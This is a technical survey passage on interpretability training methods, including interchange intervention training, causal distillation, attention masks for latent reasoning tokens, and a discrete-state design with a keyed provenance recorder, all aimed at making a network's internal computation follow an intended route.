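Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, every swap of the chosen variable has the same effect in the network as in the program. In one experiment, a pretrained BERT model learned to judge the logical relation between two sentences. With suitably recombined sentences added to its training data, it answered perfectly but responded correctly to very few swaps. Interchange training brought both measures close to 100%, so only this method gave the intermediate result its intended role.

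The method also improved accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. In one task, the top left of four handwritten digits determines which of the others to report, and the test set contains combinations that did not appear in training. An ordinary network scored 0% on the test set, while one with interchange training scored 93.9%.

### Matching a teacher's response to swaps

*Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) uses a teacher network in place of the program. The teacher has twelve layers, and the student is a BERT model with three or six. At each training step, the method replaces matching hidden states in both networks, at about 30% of the token positions in one layer, with states from another input. It then trains the student to match the teacher's predictions for the altered run. For example, both networks might complete "I ate some ___" while some of their states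 come from a sentence about water.

This lowered the six-layer student's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.7 to 13.6, and the three-layer student's from 29.5 to 24.9. These results show that the extra loss improves prediction, but they don't measure how closely the student's internal route matches the teacher's. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) tests this more directly. It transfers a teacher's mechanism for tracking entities to particular student heads, and uses activation patching to check whether those heads have become causally important.

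Interchange training could in principle penalize a latent reasoning model that bypasses its latent tokens. Liang and Pan's test, which moved latent states between problems, would become a training step. Consider a single attention average, and suppose that a swap changes the value vectors but not the keys. If the teacher puts mass $\rho$ on its reasoning and the swap changes the average reasoning value by $\Delta r$, the teacher's output changes by $\rho\,\Delta r$. A student with latent mass $\eta$ must match it, so

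$$\eta\,\Delta z = \rho\,\Delta r,$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change in its average latent value. A student with $\eta$ near zero would need enormous changes in its latent values to match. The loss therefore constrains the influence of the latent tokens, which is the product of their weight and their change in value. It still doesn't determine the weight alone.

### What the swaps leave free

In interchange training, the researcher decides which program the network should follow and where in the network each variable should go, as *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out. When Geiger and colleagues assigned their variable to one of BERT's first few layers, accuracy was lower than when they assigned it to layer 6 or later. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) likewise notes that different assignments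 can produce different results.

The loss also ignores every component without an assigned variable. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a network that should compute $3x + 2$ and has three nodes, only one of which is assigned a variable. Suppose the assigned node outputs $3x + 2$ and the other two output $x$ and $-x$. Swapping the assigned node always gives the right result, because the other two cancel. Swapping either of the others would change the output, but ordinary interchange training never swaps them.

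With ordinary interchange intervention training, some components outside the intended route had large effects on the output. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues' strict interchange intervention training adds a second loss, which penalizes any change in the output when components with no assigned variable are swapped. They trained small transformers this way until the models passed every swap on held-out data, whether or not the swapped components had assigned variables.

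Strict training still allows an unassigned component to add the same contribution on every input, because swapping in its contribution from another input then changes nothing. Such a constant contribution carries no information about the input. The loss constrains unassigned components only on the kind of inputs used in training, so they may become active on other kinds.

A strict loss can also be hard to satisfy. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the method to 30 small sequence-processing programs. The trained transformers failed to reproduce the program's behaviour in 21 cases, and another program took too long to compile, leaving eight usable networks.

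### Hiding the question from the answer

An attention mask restricts which tokens a head can use by setting chosen weights to exactly zero, whatever the rest of the network learns. Bhardwaj and colleagues' layer with wider value vectors makes weights easier to recover from a head's output, but does not restrict which tokens the head can use.

*Retrieve, Integrate, and Synthesize* (2026) uses a mask in a model that reasons about images with latent tokens. During training, the mask gradually blocks the answer tokens from attending to the image and the question, until they can get that information only through the latent tokens. *Pelican-VLA 0.5* (2026) uses a similar mask in a model that turns images and instructions into actions. At each training step, with some probability, the mask removes all direct links from the action positions to the perception tokens, leaving a small set of bottleneck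 tokens in between.

If a complete mask prevents every position after the latent tokens from attending to the question in any layer, the answer depends on the question only through the keys and values of the latent tokens. Two questions that lead to the same latent keys and values must then get the same answer. This removes the background route in Proposition 17, provided the mask covers the right positions.

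Leaving one position uncovered can reopen the route, because a marker after the latent tokens, or the words "The answer is", can relay information about the question to the final position. A marker before the latent tokens can do the same if later positions are allowed to attend to it.

A mask applied only part of the time gives a weaker guarantee, because unmasked training steps still reward direct use of the question. If the mask is off when the model runs, the model can take the direct route.

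*Sep-Latent* (2026) gradually lowers the attention weights on the words of each reasoning step during training, instead of blocking attention to them, so that information moves into the separator tokens between steps. As long as the weights are above zero, a value vector with a large norm can compensate for a small weight.

*HybridThinker* (2026) hides earlier steps of written reasoning but keeps the question visible. Special memory tokens have to carry whatever the model still needs from the hidden steps. But the model can also recompute a result from the question, so this design doesn't guarantee that it uses the memory tokens.

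Even a complete mask does not show where the reasoning took place, because it determines which positions the information passes through but not what is computed there. The latent tokens can read the question, so they may only copy it, and the calculation may happen at the answer positions. They have ample capacity for copying. In GPT-2, the keys and values of six latent tokens amount to 110,592 numbers, and Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that even a single final hidden state almost surely distinguishes different prompts.

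### A required path through discrete states

Belay (2026), in *Towards Computational Provenance*, removes this room for copying by forcing the computation through states that can take only 16 values. The input consists of four numbers $a, b, c, d$ between 0 and 15, and the network must compute

$$z_2 = (a+b+c) \bmod 16, \qquad z_3 = (5z_2 + d) \bmod 16, \qquad y = z_3 \bmod 8 .$$

A first transformer reads $a$, $b$ and $c$ and outputs one of 16 states for $z_2$. A second transformer receives only that state and $d$, and outputs one of 16 states for $z_3$. The final layer receives only $z_3$. The inputs $a$, $b$ and $c$ have 4,096 combinations, so the 16 states of $z_2$ cannot encode them all.

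The design guarantees the path but does not determine what the states encode. The answer depends only on $z_2 \bmod 8$, so a network trained on answers alone could use any code that preserves this remainder. Belay therefore trained the networks on the correct values of $z_2$ and $z_3$ as well as the answer, and tested them with interventions.

One intervention adds 8 to $z_2$, modulo 16. This also changes $z_3$ by 8, because $5 \cdot 8 = 40$, which is 8 modulo 16, and the last step removes the difference. For the input (1, 1, 2, 1), the intervention changes $z_2$ from 4 to 12 and $z_3$ from 5 to 13, but $y$ stays at 5. All three transformers in a replication test responded as expected from the design, and a separately trained one passed all 28,672 causal tests.

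The two runs take the same route through the network but carry different contents, and the answer does not reveal which contents each run carried. Belay adds that information to the output. A recorder logs the value of $z_2$ and protects the record with a secret key. The verified value then makes certain interchangeable words slightly more likely in a short report that accompanies the answer. For the transformer, a detector that compares the wording with the 16 possible patterns identified the state correctly in both runs of all 256 test pairs. This works only if the recorder, the verifier and the secret keys are trustworthy, because the text shows which state the system recorded but cannot prove that this was the true state.

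Belay also trained three ordinary four-layer transformers on the answers alone, and all three reached 100% accuracy. In the one Belay examined, linear probes at 20 places in the network recovered $z_2$ at most 23.8% of the time and $z_2 \bmod 8$ at most 45.5% of the time. These rates are above the 6.25% and 12.5% expected from guessing, but below the standard Belay had set in advance for testing a state with interventions. The network may store the intermediate result in a form that linear probes cannot read, or it may reach the answer without computing that result.
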